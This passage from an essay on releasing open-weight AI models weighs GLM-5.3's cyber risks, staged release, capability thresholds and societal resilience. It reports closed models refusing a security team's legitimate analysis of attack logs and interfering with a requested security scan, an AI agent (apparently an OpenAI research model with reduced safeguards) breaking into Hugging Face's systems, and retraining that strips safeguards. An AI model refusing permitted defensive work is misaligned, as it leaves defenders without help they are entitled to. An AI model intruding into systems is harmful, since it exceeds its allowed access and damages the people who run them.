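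Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to be a little wary of Anthropic's comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so its ability isn't in much doubt. The tests are also relevant to opportunistic misusers, who are the right group to consider because sophisticated adversaries could retrain the model anyway. A safeguard that fails against simple techniques will hardly stop opportunistic misusers. The tests don't measure how much harm anyone has done with the model.

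Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the weights had been out for over a month and not much seemed to have changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. The flaws in PHP, other serious vulnerabilities and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed. By the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

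The events of October are weak evidence against GLM-5.3 in particular. Defenders using American closed models found the PHP flaws, and a rise in published vulnerabilities partly reflects defenders looking harder. Lambert himself thinks cryptocurrency thefts are a bad indicator, because they were common long before. The rise in attacks that Britain's NCSC reported is more worrying, since it began just after Z.ai published the weights. But the agency named cheap open models as only one of several causes, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A quiet month after a release is also weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to learn how to use a new tool.

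Lambert describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert points out that this is only one step in an attack, because the attacker still has to plant the website and get people to visit it. However, criminals have had decades of practice at getting people to click on links, whereas most of them couldn't have made the website themselves.

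### The defenders at Hugging Face

Supporters of open models can also point to a case from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. Its security team wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Commey, the team first tried leading closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, which it ran on its own equipment. This also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive material in the records from reaching an outside company.

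The story is probably true, but it comes from Hugging Face itself. The company didn't name the providers, and nobody outside it seems to know how often the models refused or how long it would have taken to get an exemption. Hugging Face also makes money from open models and signed the July letter. Still, we would expect such refusals, because a filter can recognise attack commands much more easily than it can determine whether the person sending them is the attacker or the victim. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the head of another team reports that the safeguards of two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also interfered when the team asked for a security scan of its own software.

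These cases are good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hamper defenders, and that defenders benefit from having a model under their own control. They are weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation even though CAISI, the American testing centre, found it significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models. Commey suggests that providers could give identified emergency responders a special mode with fewer refusals and a full record of its use, or that operators of important systems could keep a vetted model on their own premises without anyone publishing it. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on closed services and having a vetted model of one's own in reserve. A large company could easily arrange this, but a charity with one part-time technician probably couldn't, and the charity would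 benefit more from a model that anyone can download.

The break-in also counts against the view that closed models are safe because they are closed. OpenAI's investigation found that one of its own research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. OpenAI had not published that model's weights or given the public access to it.

### What each release option depends on

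In a staged release, a developer gives the model to larger and larger groups and watches for problems. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights. The method depends on early users resembling later ones, much as the argument for open access depends on users resembling people in general. Carefully chosen partners are unlikely to show a developer what a fraudster would do. A public stage is more informative, but people who plan to misuse a model have good reason to wait for the weights, because the developer can't monitor them once they have them.

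Giving the model to defenders first depends on the premise about containment, in a modest form. Selected defenders have to finish protecting themselves before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey derives the chance of this for a typical defender. If defenders install protection at a rate of *μ* per year and the head start lasts *τ* years, it is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

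where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. In the baseline, *μ* is 2.5, so a defender takes about five months on average. A head start of two weeks, like the one Z.ai gave, would then succeed about 9% of the time, one of five months 55%, and one of unlimited length 72%. The exact figures mean little because the rates are invented, but two weeks is clearly too short if protection takes months. As with the disclosure of software flaws, the best length depends on how fast the repair can spread. Commey would tie the release to results, such as tested patches and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise install them, instead of a date.

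Which defenders get the model early matters as much as how long a head start they get. Banks and cloud providers can protect themselves and their customers, but many attacks go through software that a few volunteers maintain. If nobody gives those volunteers the model, the head start only helps organizations that needed it less than they did.

Under a capability threshold, a developer promises to restrict a model if tests show that it can do something specified in advance, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer is trying to satisfy the premise that the harm is small compared with the good, by publishing only models whose worst feasible use is tolerable. The developer doesn't have to assume anything about how many users are malicious, which is a great advantage when nobody can count them. The approach does require good tests, and for open weights the testers have to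 assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested them by retraining them for harmful purposes. It reported that even then they didn't reach its threshold for high capability. Yet according to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and the best models tested came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. If the threshold is too high, a model can stay below it and still add to the danger.

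Zhang argues that developers also need to specify what kind of attacker they have in mind, and proposes describing that attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model might be useless to an untrained person with a few weeks but very useful to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had laboratories, scientists and several years. Publishing the weights makes the model available to both, so testing it only with untrained people isn't enough to clear it for release.

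Developers may also be able to make a model less dangerous before they publish it by leaving harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. If it works reliably, the choice between openness and safety becomes easier in biology, where most people don't need the dangerous details. It would help less with hacking, because fixing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it.

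The remaining option is to prepare society for malicious people having the technology, which researchers call societal resilience. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He takes it to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning people, and that organisations therefore have to prepare.

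Resilience is the ability to resist an attack, keep essential services running during it, and recover and adapt afterwards. Examples from Bengio and colleagues include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines, and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. These measures don't depend on most users being good or on developers keeping their models secret, and they also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals. But somebody has to build them in time, so resilience relies on the premise about containment more than any other option does. It can complement either open or closed models, but if it is the only protection, it has to work against everyone who downloads the weights.

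There is little evidence so far on how well such measures work against attacks that use AI. Few organisations have a strong reason to pay for them, because most of the benefit goes to others. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience, but most of the other sums are small. The British government's grants for protecting society's systems from AI total at most £4 million, while OpenAI and its partners have pledged $500 billion for data centres over four years. Hospitals, waterworks and volunteer programmers will have to do much of the work, and they have no say in when a developer publishes its weights.
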